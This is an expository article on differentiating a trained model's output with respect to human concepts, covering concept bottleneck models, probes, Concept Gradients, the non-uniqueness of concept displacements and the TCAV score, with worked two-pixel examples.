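# Derivatives of a model's output with respect to human concepts it never took as inputs

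## What it would mean to differentiate by a concept

A concept derivative is the rate at which a trained model's output changes as a human concept, such as "striped" or "enlarged heart", becomes more present in the input. People want such derivatives in order to explain a model's answers in ordinary terms. They are harder to define than ordinary derivatives because most models do not take concepts as inputs. For example, a classifier might take a photograph of a bird and compute a score for each of 200 species. The western gull gets the highest score, and a user asks how much the white breast contributed, meaning how much the gull score would rise if the breast were slightly whiter. But the classifier's inputs are pixels, so it has no input for the whiteness of the breast that we could differentiate with respect to.

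### Gradients, directions and the chain rule

A classifier of this kind is a function from one list of numbers to another. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network turns them into 200 scores through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is that layer's activation. Each activation corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, so a small change in the numbers is a small step in some direction.

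*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) describes a neural network as a program built from elementary operations, with adjustable parameters, that software can differentiate from end to end. Training uses derivatives with respect to the parameters, while explanation methods hold the parameters fixed and differentiate with respect to the input or an activation.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 on an arbitrary scale. A single hidden layer computes a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁x₂, so its activation is (3, 2), and the gull score is f = 2a₁ + a₂² = 10. Raising x₁ to 1.01 raises the score to 10.1004, a slope of 10.04. A step of 0.001 gives a slope of 10.004. As the step shrinks, the slope approaches 10, which is the derivative of the score with respect to x₁ with x₂ held fixed. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 6, so the gradient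 is ∇f = (10, 6).

The chain rule yields the same numbers layer by layer. At this point the score rises by 2 per unit of a₁ and by 2a₂ = 4 per unit of a₂. A small increase in x₁ raises a₁ by the same amount and a₂ by twice as much, since x₂ = 2. Multiplying the slopes along each route from the pixel to the score and adding the products gives 2·1 + 4·2 = 10. Automatic differentiation, the software technique used to train nearly all neural networks, does this calculation through every layer of a real network.

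If both pixels brighten at the same rate, the input moves in the direction v = (1, 1), and the score rises at the rate 10·1 + 6·1 = 16. This is the directional derivative, ∇f·v. Doubling v doubles it, so some textbooks first scale v to length one. Whether to do so matters a good deal once v stands for a concept, because one unit of "white breast" need not be one unit of distance. We can also take a directional derivative inside the network, where the gradient of the score with respect to the activation is (2, 4) and v is a direction in which the activation might move. All these slopes are local. For example, the derivative with respect to the first pixel is 18 at x = (2, 2), rather than 10.

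None of this answers the user's question, because the classifier has 150,528 partial derivatives per species, one for each input number, and "white breast" is not among the inputs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a gap between two vector spaces. The axes of the model's space are pixels or activations, the axes of the human space are concepts, and an interpretation is a function from the model's space to the human one. Saliency maps, which colour each pixel of a picture according to its derivative, stay within the model's space. A map for the gull might highlight the breast, but the user would still have to guess whether the whiteness, the texture of the feathers or the outline of the body against the sea mattered.

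### Models with a place for the concept

Some models do have a variable for the concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks with two stages. The first predicts a list of named concepts c₁, …, cₖ from the image, and the second computes the answer from those predictions alone. If the second stage is the function r(c₁, …, cₖ), the derivative of the answer with respect to concept j is ∂r/∂cⱼ, an ordinary partial derivative that anyone with access to the model can compute.

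Koh and colleagues used 11,788 bird photographs and 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The second stage was a single linear layer, so the derivative of a species score with respect to an attribute's score is one weight, the same for every photograph. For knee X-rays, they used ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a small three-layer network that computes the severity of arthritis from them. The derivative of severity with respect to a concept differs from patient to patient, but is just as easy to obtain. On birds, the bottleneck models were modestly less accurate than a standard network, misclassifying 20 to 24 per cent of test images, depending on how the stages were trained, against 17.5 per cent. On knees, they did slightly better than the standard network.

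Such a derivative needs careful interpretation because, as Koh and colleagues stress, they change the predicted concept inside the model, not the concept in reality. If swelling accompanies arthritis, a model may put weight on swelling, although inducing swelling in a patient would not cause the disease. The derivative's meaning also depends on how the concepts were labeled. Because the bird annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes of the majority, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having them. "White breast" in a model trained this way is arguably closer to "belongs to a species with a white breast" than to anything visible in a particular photograph.

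The slot for a concept may also contain other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training requires the concept to be recoverable from its slot but does nothing to keep other information out. In the worst case, the slot could encode the entire image. Changing the slot then changes that other information too, so they add a penalty that pushes each slot to carry only what its concept determines. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects to making this the general aim. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a classifier without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless some of the missing information leaks in through other slots. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that, with suitable training, such leakage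 can be compatible with accurate answers and useful corrections by hand. That is a good reason to tolerate leakage in a working model, but it does not make the derivative easier to interpret, because a small change in a leaky slot can still change more than the labelled concept.

Even with a clean slot for the concept, we must choose how to treat the other concepts. The partial derivative ∂r/∂cⱼ holds them fixed, so the breast gets whiter while the belly stays the same. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the user instead fixes the values of some concepts, and the model redraws the rest from a distribution that depends on them. Making the breast whiter would then usually make the belly whiter too, and the gull score would change by a different amount.

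Developers must also decide to use a bottleneck model before training, and the original form needs expensive concept labels for every training image. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nonetheless applies the general idea to language models, with a design whose output scores split into contributions from named concepts. The gull classifier has no such structure, so any explanation of it in terms of white breasts has to be post-hoc, meaning made for the finished model without retraining it.

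### Specifying a concept afterwards

When a model is already trained, someone has to supply the concept from outside. *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) treats the concept in the most general way, as a function g that takes the same input as the model and returns a number for the degree to which the concept is present. The function can also start from an activation instead of the raw input. In either case, it must share its starting point with the model and have a gradient.

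A formula can define some concepts. In the two-pixel example, if both pixels lie on the breast, "white breast" could be their mean brightness, g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, with gradient (½, ½). Bai and colleagues mention the perimeter and circularity of cells as concepts that a formula can define for a medical model. But the formula may need information that new images lack. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) wanted to relate a tumour classifier to the size and texture of cell nuclei, which they could measure only where annotators had outlined the nuclei. They measured 300 such patches of breast tissue and fitted a linear regression from a layer's activation to the measured value. The fitted function then serves as g for any image. They checked it by the quality of the fit, which was acceptable in the early layers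 for most of the measurements. For the Euler coefficient, which describes the pieces and holes in a shape, the fit was so unstable that they suspected the regression had found a random direction.

Most people can sort photographs by whether they show a white breast, though hardly anyone could write a formula for "white breast" that works on real photographs. Kim and colleagues let the user define a concept by this kind of sorting, with a set of example images (about thirty from a search engine, in some of their experiments) and a contrasting set of random ones. The next step is to train a probe, a small model that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) cut a trained network at a chosen layer, so that one part turns the input into an activation and the other turns the activation into an answer.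 They then train the probe on a small validation set with concept labels, so the network's original training data need no such labels. The probe's output serves as g. If the probe is linear, g rises most steeply in the same direction from every point, and concept activation vectors are built on that direction. The method of Bai and colleagues also allows probes whose gradient changes direction from point to point.

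An accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activation, but not whether the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that this is because the probe and the original model are trained separately. He reviews one experiment in which every training example had the same value of the property, so the property was useless for the model's task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it. In another, non-linear probes scored well even on randomly assigned labels, which they could only have memorised. The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also distinguishes what a probe can decode from what a model depends on. A directional derivative does depend on the model, because ∇f comes from the model's own later layers. If a small move along v doesn't change the gull score, the derivative is zero however accurate the probe is.

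Probes can also make the opposite error and miss a concept. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their standard bird network, the probes got 9.3 per cent of the attribute labels wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. A trained network may not represent the user's concept in a form that a simple probe can recover, in which case g only roughly matches what the user meant.

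A concept can also be defined by a text description, without examples. This is usually done with CLIP, a pair of networks trained together to map images and their descriptions to nearby points in a shared space. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) fitted one linear layer that maps an ordinary image model's features into CLIP's space. They then encoded a phrase such as "red food" with the text half of CLIP and computed the cosine of the angle between the phrase's vector and the image's mapped features. That cosine is a concept function because it takes an image and returns a score for how well the image matches "red food". On a dataset with attribute labels, scores of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

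*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) works in the opposite direction, mapping text into the activation space of the model under study. Moayeri and colleagues had found this direction less effective for classification, so Nicolson and colleagues add a training term that penalises failure to recover text features after mapping them into that space and back. This gives a vector v for each phrase, and they take the derivative of a class score along v. (The dot product of v with an activation would give a linear g.) To test the method, they removed from a chest X-ray dataset all patients who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and trained a classifier on the remaining data. Of the fifty sentences with the largest derivatives for "collapsed lung", 44 referred to support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. The method can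 therefore reveal a real dependence of the model on a concept given only in words. However, the rankings were noisy, and Nicolson and colleagues could not tell whether the noise came from the model, the translation from CLIP or the gradients.

### From two functions to one derivative

Bai and colleagues ask whether we can "take the derivative of model output with respect to post-hoc concepts" when nobody trained the model to take concepts as inputs. The question is well defined once the user has both the score f and a concept function g. For a single input number x, the derivative is f′(x)/g′(x) by the chain rule, as long as g′(x) is not zero. For example, if the score rises by 6 per unit of x and the concept by 2 per unit of x, then the score rises by 3 per unit of the concept.

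A photograph has many input numbers, and different changes to them can raise the concept by the same amount. In the two-pixel example, the mean brightness rises by one unit if both pixels brighten by one, and the score then rises at a rate of 16. It also rises by one unit if the first pixel alone brightens by two, but the score then rises at a rate of 20. Each of these movements, (1, 1) and (2, 0), is a concept displacement, meaning a direction v in which the input or activation moves when the concept rises by one unit, so that ∇g·v = 1. The corresponding derivative of the score is ∇f·v.

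In the gull photograph, one displacement whitens only the breast feathers. Another also whitens the belly, as tends to happen across real birds, and a third brightens the whole photograph, as a longer exposure would. A probe for "white breast" might register the same increase in all three cases even though the gull score changes differently in each. Measuring how much the white breast matters therefore requires first choosing which displacement counts as changing it.

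## When the derivative exists and when it is not unique

A user does not always have to choose between displacements. Sometimes only one exists, and sometimes all of them give the same derivative.

### Cases with a single answer

A single input number x can move only along a line, so the ratio f′(x)/g′(x) was enough in that case. The condition that g′(x) is not zero ensures that, close to the current input, each value of the concept c = g(x) corresponds to exactly one x. Without this condition, the derivative may not exist. For example, let g = x² and f = x, and consider the point x = 0. A small positive c could come from x = √c or x = −√c, so the concept does not determine the output, and the slope of each branch is infinite at c = 0.

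With many input numbers, the corresponding condition is that ∇g is not the zero vector, since otherwise no displacement v can satisfy ∇g·v = 1. A gradient close to zero can make the derivative very large. Many probes output a probability p, computed with a logistic curve whose slope is p(1 − p). That slope is 0.25 for a photograph with p = 0.5 and about 0.001 for one with p = 0.999. If the two photographs are otherwise alike, the derivative per unit of probability is about 250 times larger for the second, only because the probe's output has levelled off.

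The derivative is also unique when the output depends on the input only through the concept, so that f(x) = h(g(x)) for some function h. By the chain rule, ∇f = h′(c)∇g, so every displacement v with ∇g·v = 1 gives the same derivative, ∇f·v = h′(c). Suppose the gull score in the two-pixel example were (x₁ + x₂)². If the concept g is mean brightness, the score equals 4g² and its derivative is 8g, which is 12 at the input (1, 2). The gradient of the score there is (6, 6), so the displacements (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give 12.

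Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, require interpretable models to have this property: a change to the input that leaves every concept unchanged should also leave the output unchanged. To first order, this means the output's gradient is a weighted sum of the concepts' gradients. With one concept, the two gradients must be parallel, but they can be parallel at one input and not at others. In a toy experiment, Barbiero and colleagues trained a small network with a penalty on any mismatch between the gradients at the single point (0.7, 0.8). After about 1,000 passes through the data, the gradients were parallel there but not throughout the input space. They were parallel everywhere only in a network built to compute its output from the concept, as a bottleneck model does.

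The chain rule also gives an exact answer when there are as many concepts as input numbers and the Jacobian, the matrix of every concept's slope along every input, has an inverse. The concept values then determine the input locally, so the output is an ordinary function of the concepts. If we describe the two pixels by their mean brightness m and their difference d = x₁ − x₂, raising m by one unit with d fixed moves the input by (1, 1), and the derivative of the original gull score with respect to m is 16. If we instead describe them by m and x₂, raising m by one unit with x₂ fixed moves the input by (2, 0), and the derivative is 20.

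The mean brightness is the same function in both descriptions. Its derivative differs because a partial derivative holds the other variables fixed, and the other variable is different. A forum thread called *The second fundamental confusion of calculus* reproduces a general version from Roger Penrose's *The Road to Reality*. If we keep X = x and replace y with Y = x + y, the derivative with respect to X is the derivative with respect to x minus the derivative with respect to y, although X and x are the same quantity. So even here, the derivative depends on the whole list of concepts. Nobody will supply 150,528 concepts for the gull photograph, so in practice there are far fewer concepts than inputs.

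### Why the general case has no single answer

Take one concept, many inputs and a non-zero ∇g. We can split the gradient of the output into a part along ∇g and a part at right angles to it:

∇f = λ∇g + r, where λ = (∇f·∇g)/‖∇g‖² and ∇g·r = 0.

Here ‖∇g‖ is the length of ∇g, and r is the leftover. Since ∇g·v = 1 for every concept displacement v, the derivative along v is ∇f·v = λ + r·v. If r is zero, the gradients are parallel and the derivative is λ for every displacement. If r is not zero, choose any number t and set

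v = ∇g/‖∇g‖² + t r/‖r‖².

This v still satisfies ∇g·v = 1 because r is at right angles to ∇g. This v also gives ∇f·v = λ + t, and since t can be any number, so can the derivative.

For the original two-pixel score, ∇f = (10, 6) and ∇g = (½, ½), so λ = 16 and r = (2, −2). All of these displacements raise the mean brightness by one unit:

| Displacement | Length | Derivative of the gull score |
|---|---|---|
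| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 16 |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 20 |
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 12 |
| (−3, 5) | 5.83 | 0 |
| (−4, 6) | 7.21 | −4 |

In the last two rows, the first pixel darkens while the second brightens by more. The breast gets whiter on average, yet the score stays the same or falls. More extreme derivatives need longer displacements. If we add to (1, 1) a movement of length at most ρ that does not change the mean brightness, the derivative differs from 16 by at most ρ‖r‖, or about 2.83ρ. More data would not narrow the range, because we already know f and g exactly.

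The gull photograph can change in 150,527 independent directions without changing the concept to first order. The gradients of the gull score and the concept are parallel only if the score has zero slope along all of these directions, which is very unlikely unless someone built the model that way.

Bai and colleagues arrive at the same set of answers through inverse functions. They consider every smooth function k that turns a concept value back into an input, so that g(k(c)) = c near the current value. Such a function is in effect a rule for editing the picture, because it specifies one image for each degree of whiteness. Their theorem is that its derivative always has the form

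k′(c) = ∇g† + w, where ∇g·w = 0.

Once we fix an editing rule k, which gives an input k(c) with concept value g(k(c)) = c, the score f(k(c)) is an ordinary function of c with an ordinary derivative. A different rule can give a different derivative. Differentiating g(k(c)) = c gives ∇g·k′(c) = 1. The pseudo-inverse of ∇g, written ∇g† and equal to ∇g/‖∇g‖² for a single concept, satisfies the same equation, so k′(c) and ∇g† can differ only by a vector at right angles to ∇g.

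They illustrate this with an input of two numbers, where x₁ measures colour and x₂ measures shape. The concept is colour, c = x₁, and the output is y = x₁ − x₂. Starting from the input (1, 0), the possible straight-line editing rules are k(c) = (c, α(c − 1)), where α is the amount by which shape changes per unit of colour. The output along such a rule is c − α(c − 1), so its derivative is 1 − α. The derivative is 1 if shape stays fixed (α = 0), 0 if shape changes at the same rate as colour (α = 1), and −2 if it changes three times as fast (α = 3). Penrose's change of variables corresponds to α = −1, which keeps x₁ + x₂ fixed and gives a derivative of 2.

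Bai and colleagues hold that any nonzero α gives the wrong score. That is right if the user wants to know the effect of colour at a fixed shape. But suppose the model grades peppers that grow longer as they redden. Someone who asks how the grade changes as a pepper reddens on the plant would want the α that real peppers follow. The functions f and g are the same for both questions, so they do not determine which α to use.

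### The same problem with totals and averages

Researchers in causal inference meet this difficulty when they study the effect of a total. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use the example of total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their invented numbers, setting the total to a medium level gives an 80 per cent chance of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but a 10 per cent chance if LDL is low and HDL is high. In a second version, which corresponds to f = h(g(x)), the risk depends only on the total, so both combinations give 30 per cent.

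In the ambiguous case, Spirtes and Scheines say the most informative answer is the whole range of effects. A researcher could also assign probabilities to the different routes, or answer "can't tell". Reporting a single value from the range without saying that others are possible would be misleading. They point out that a randomised trial would do this, since its results would not reveal that they depended on the particular diet or drug. For concept derivatives, the whole range is also unhelpful, because it contains every real number unless the user first limits the displacements.

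The linear version has the same algebra as the proof above. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) studies a treatment that is a weighted sum of components, with weights αⱼ, where each component has its own effect βⱼ on the outcome. If the components move by dⱼ when the total rises by one unit, then Σαⱼdⱼ = 1 and the outcome changes by Σβⱼdⱼ. The weights correspond to ∇g and the effects to ∇f. The change in the outcome is the same for every choice of dⱼ only if the effects are proportional to the weights. For years of schooling, this would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school. Tsao and colleagues argue that any causal claim about such a total assumes something about how the components move, even if researchers don't state it.

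In their simulations, the choice of displacement can change even the sign of the result. With two components of equal weight, they compare the displacement (2, −1) with (½, ½), which a standard estimation method implicitly uses in their set-up. When both components have an effect of 2, both displacements give 2. If the first component's effect is −1 instead, they give −4 and 0.5. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) has a toy model in which whether there is an effect at all depends on which variable is changed. X₁ influences Y₁, while Y₂ influences X₂. Raising the average of the two Xs through X₁ changes the average of the Ys, but raising it through X₂ does not.

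A user can make the derivative unique again by permitting fewer displacements. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) proves this for averages over geographic zones. In a linear model, setting a zone's average to a given value has a well-defined effect if and only if the effects within the zone are homogeneous along the permitted directions. This condition always holds if the only permitted change is a uniform shift of the whole zone. Likewise, if we may only brighten both pixels equally, the derivative of the gull score is 16, regardless of how the score would change in other directions.

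### The shortest displacement

The Concept Gradients method uses only the shortest displacement. Every displacement is the sum of ∇g/‖∇g‖² and some vector w perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras its squared length is 1/‖∇g‖² + ‖w‖². This is smallest when w is zero. The shortest displacement is therefore v = ∇g/‖∇g‖², and the derivative is (∇f·∇g)/‖∇g‖², which is the λ of the proof. For the two pixels, the displacement is (1, 1) and the derivative is 16. For colour and shape, the displacement is (1, 0) and the derivative is 1.

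Bai and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that it holds all orthogonal factors fixed and aligns the displacement v as closely as possible with ∇g. Alignment is not a separate reason to choose the shortest v, because the cosine of the angle between v and ∇g is 1/(‖∇g‖‖v‖), which is largest when v is shortest. Their only independent argument is therefore that the choice holds orthogonal factors fixed.

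The shortest displacement keeps fixed every quantity whose gradient is at right angles to ∇g. In their example, that includes shape, because colour and shape are the two input coordinates and the concept function is colour exactly. But suppose the concept function is a probe that also responds a little to shape, g = x₁ + ½x₂. Its gradient is (1, ½) and the shortest displacement is (0.8, 0.4), so shape moves by 0.4 and the derivative of y = x₁ − x₂ is 0.4. The displacement (1, 0) also raises the probe's output by one unit, but it holds shape fixed and gives a derivative of 1. The pseudo-inverse separates colour from shape only if their gradients are at right angles, even though people may think of them as separate factors.

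For photographs, we have little reason to expect this. If most birds in a probe's training data have breasts and bellies of the same colour, the probe may well respond to both, and the shortest displacement would then whiten the belly along with the breast. Which displacement is shortest also depends on how we measure length, so rescaling one input can change the answer.

Bai and colleagues also claim that when several functions could link the concept to the output, their method picks the one with the smallest gradient and so "avoids overestimating concept importance". Their own example contradicts this, because the derivative is ½ when α = ½ and 0 when α = 1, both smaller than the 1 that the method gives. Whenever the leftover is not zero, some displacement gives a derivative of zero. The method minimises the length of the movement in the input, not the response of the output. An earlier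 version of the paper, *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022), claimed only that the method works through the smallest part of the input space that captures the concept. This weaker claim is correct to first order.

The stronger claim is also partly true. The derivative's absolute value is at most ‖∇f‖‖v‖, so the shortest displacement has the lowest bound. For the two pixels, the bound is about 16.5 for (1, 1), 23.3 for (2, 0) and 68 for (−3, 5). The method therefore rules out the very large values that a long displacement could produce. It also gives the average derivative if every extra movement w is as likely as its opposite.

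Real inputs rarely vary so evenly, and when they don't, the method can err in either direction. Suppose that in all real images shape rises by one unit whenever colour does. The output x₁ − x₂ then never changes with colour, but the method still gives a derivative of 1. Now suppose two inputs are always equal, the model uses only the first (f = x₁) and the concept function uses only the second (g = x₂). The gradients are at right angles, so the method gives zero, although the output rises one for one with the concept across all real images. Bai and colleagues recognise this second danger, which is one reason they train the concept function to resemble the model.

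### What the concept does not carry

The leftover r = ∇f − λ∇g is useful to know alongside the derivative. If the output depends on the input only through the concept, λ equals h′(c) and the leftover is zero. Otherwise, r captures how the output responds to all the small changes that don't change the concept. The ratio ‖r‖²/‖∇f‖², which runs from 0 to 1, gives the leftover's size as a share of the output's local behaviour. It is 8/136, or about 0.06, for the two-pixel score, and 0.5 for colour and shape.

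The leftover also determines how much the derivative depends on the choice of displacement. For two displacements v₁ and v₂, the derivatives differ by r·(v₁ − v₂). Tsao and colleagues also derive this formula for the effects of totals. With v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1), the difference is (2, −2)·(1, −1) = 4, which is the gap between 20 and 16. If the leftover is short, people who disagree moderately about the displacement will still get similar derivatives.

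A concept can be important even when the leftover is large. If f = x₁ + 10x₂ and the concept is x₁, the shortest displacement gives a derivative of 1, while the leftover's share is about 0.99. The concept has a steady effect on the output, but the other input has a much larger one. We should expect large leftover shares for most single concepts in image models, because a classifier of 200 bird species, for example, must respond to much more than the whiteness of the breast.

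Barbiero and colleagues use a score that extends this share to several outputs and concepts. It measures how far the output gradients lie outside the space spanned by the concept gradients, from 0 for a complete match to 1 for no match. They applied it to Qwen2.5, a language model, treating its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out along with its answer) as the set of concepts. They conclude from scores above 0.8 that the model's predictions are largely independent of the information in the written reasoning. That may be too strong, because the score compares gradients at particular inputs and doesn't show whether the answer would stay the same if someone replaced the whole chain of thought.

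Barbiero and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 labelled concepts built into it. The score fell below 0.1 once they included the 500 or so most active concepts. Part of such a fall is automatic, because adding a concept can enlarge the space that the concepts' gradients span but never shrink it. A low score is therefore more impressive when fewer concepts are included. When they switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, the score dropped to almost zero, but the model's predictions got worse.

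## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

One of the most popular ways to choose a displacement is to learn it from example images. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), Kim and colleagues find the direction in activation space that separates images with the concept from random images, then move the activation in the same direction for every input. Many later methods build on TCAV or try to fix its problems.

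### From example images to a score

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's zebra score. The user first collects a set of striped images and a set of random ones, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A convolutional layer produces a grid with several numbers at each position, and the method joins these numbers into one long list for each image.

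The user then trains a linear classifier to tell the activations of the two sets apart. For an activation a, the classifier computes u·a + b and assigns the image to the concept if the result is positive. The activations for which the result is zero form a flat boundary, and u is perpendicular to it. Dividing u by its length gives the concept activation vector (CAV), the unit vector v = u/‖u‖, which points towards the activations of the striped images.

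Next, the user takes a set of zebra photographs. Let h be the function by which the later layers turn an activation into the zebra score. For a photograph x with activation a, the conceptual sensitivity is the directional derivative of that score along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(a)·v.

The TCAV score is the share of the photographs for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

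We can work this out for the two-pixel example, where a₁ is the sum of the pixels, a₂ is their product and the gull score is h = 2a₁ + a₂². The gradient with respect to the activation is (2, 2a₂). Suppose the classifier for "white breast" has the normal u = (4, −3), whose length is 5, so that v = (0.8, −0.6). Four gull photographs then give these values:

| Pixels | Activation | ∇h | Conceptual sensitivity |
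|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| (1, ½) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.4 |
| (1, 5) | (6, 5) | (2, 10) | −4.4 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

If the concept function is the classifier's output, g(a) = u·a + b, the shortest concept displacement is u/‖u‖², which is (0.16, −0.12) here. This is the CAV divided by 5, so the derivative per unit of g for the photograph in the top row is 1.6/5 = 0.32. Dividing by 5 doesn't change the sign of any derivative, so the TCAV score stays the same.

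To check what a CAV stands for, Kim and colleagues sorted images by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because the CEOs in the example images wore suits and ties. They also measured the linear classifiers' accuracy on new images. Accuracy was high for colours at every layer, and for people and objects it was higher at later layers.

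### Testing for chance

A linear classifier always has a normal, so even two sets of random images produce a CAV. Photographs of one class often have similar gradients, so a meaningless CAV can get a TCAV score close to 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with the same concept images but a new batch of random images each time. They then run a two-sided t-test on the TCAV scores, with the null hypothesis that their mean is 0.5. The expected mean is 0.5 if both sets are random, because swapping the sets reverses the CAV and flips the sign of every sensitivity. They halve the usual significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses, and discard concepts that fail the test.

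In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, for example, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a concept matters. If 500 scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.009 and the result is significant, even though the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the photographs. The test also can't detect a problem with the concept images, since every run uses the same ones. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different test, which compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images. The scores of these random CAVs usually average close to 0.5, but not always exactly 0.5.

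The random images also help define the concept, because the classifier learns whatever separates the two sets. Kim and colleagues use this in relative CAVs, which replace the random images with examples of related concepts. To distinguish stripes from other textures, for instance, they contrast striped images with a mix of dotted and meshed ones. The sensitivity along this vector is the effect of becoming more striped and less dotted or meshed, which may differ from the effect of adding stripes to a plain surface. Relative CAVs are useful for concepts such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs tend to be similar.

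### The early experiments

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and a related network, Inception V3. As expected, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This fitted an earlier visualisation of what a network had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, which included an arm holding it. "Female" was highly relevant to aprons, although gender was not among the labels the networks had learned to predict.

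These findings are plausible, but nobody knew how much the concepts mattered to the networks. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which they could estimate this. It contained images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the image. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. Without noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 0.3, a random word replaced the correct caption in about 30 per cent of the images. A network could learn to recognise the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they measured each network's accuracy on images without captions, which should stay high only if the network uses the picture.

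They then trained CAVs for the pictures and for the captions, shuffling the other pixels in the caption examples. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture at every noise level, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the accuracy without captions rose with the noise, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is good evidence that TCAV can detect large differences in what a network relies on, but the experiment was small. Accuracy without captions is also a rough measure, because removing a caption produces an image unlike those in the training data.

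Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps on 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw images and saliency maps for one network, trained with either perfect or random captions, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a ten-point scale. Participants identified the more important one only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The result is evidence against these saliency maps, but it is little evidence of how well people understand TCAV, because the participants never saw any TCAV scores.

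Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant concept had a low one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This was consistent with the network often mistaking grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. Kim and colleagues did not test whether that would fix the errors, so the TCAV score is only a possible explanation for them.

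### Counting signs instead of measuring slopes

In the two-pixel example, the TCAV score is 0.75, but the average sensitivity is −0.35, because one large negative slope outweighs three smaller positive ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities and that one could use the magnitudes instead. A concept that raises the class score for every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, whether it raises it slightly or a great deal. Comparing the TCAV scores of two concepts therefore doesn't show which has the larger effect.

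A user can report the sensitivities themselves, but has to choose a unit for them. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) examines models that grade second-language speech, which output a number instead of a class. It compares the direction of the CAV with the gradient of the predicted grade, and scales the CAV by the average length of the activations at its layer so that values from different layers and models are comparable. One unit of the concept is then a movement as long as a typical activation. This is a reasonable way to standardize distance, but the same distance can be a large change in one concept and a small change in another.

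At some layers, counting signs gives no information about how the effect varies between photographs. Suppose everything after the chosen layer amounts to an affine map, h(a) = m·a + c. The gradient is then m at every activation, so S(x) = m·v for every photograph, and the TCAV score is 1 if m·v is positive and 0 otherwise. This happens at the last convolutional layer of common image classifiers such as ResNet-50, where only averaging and a linear layer remain. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their main experiments for this reason. At these layers, m·v is still a valid derivative, and reporting it instead of the TCAV score would lose no information.

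### Variation between random samples

Repeating the analysis with different random images might change a TCAV score from 0.7 to 0.5. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied whether using more random images would solve this. They increased the number of random images, N, but kept the concept images fixed because these are hard to collect. For CAVs trained by logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, they proved under fairly mild assumptions that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N. The sensitivity for each photograph is a weighted sum of the CAV's coordinates, so its variance falls at the same rate. Their experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text showed the same pattern for the vectors.

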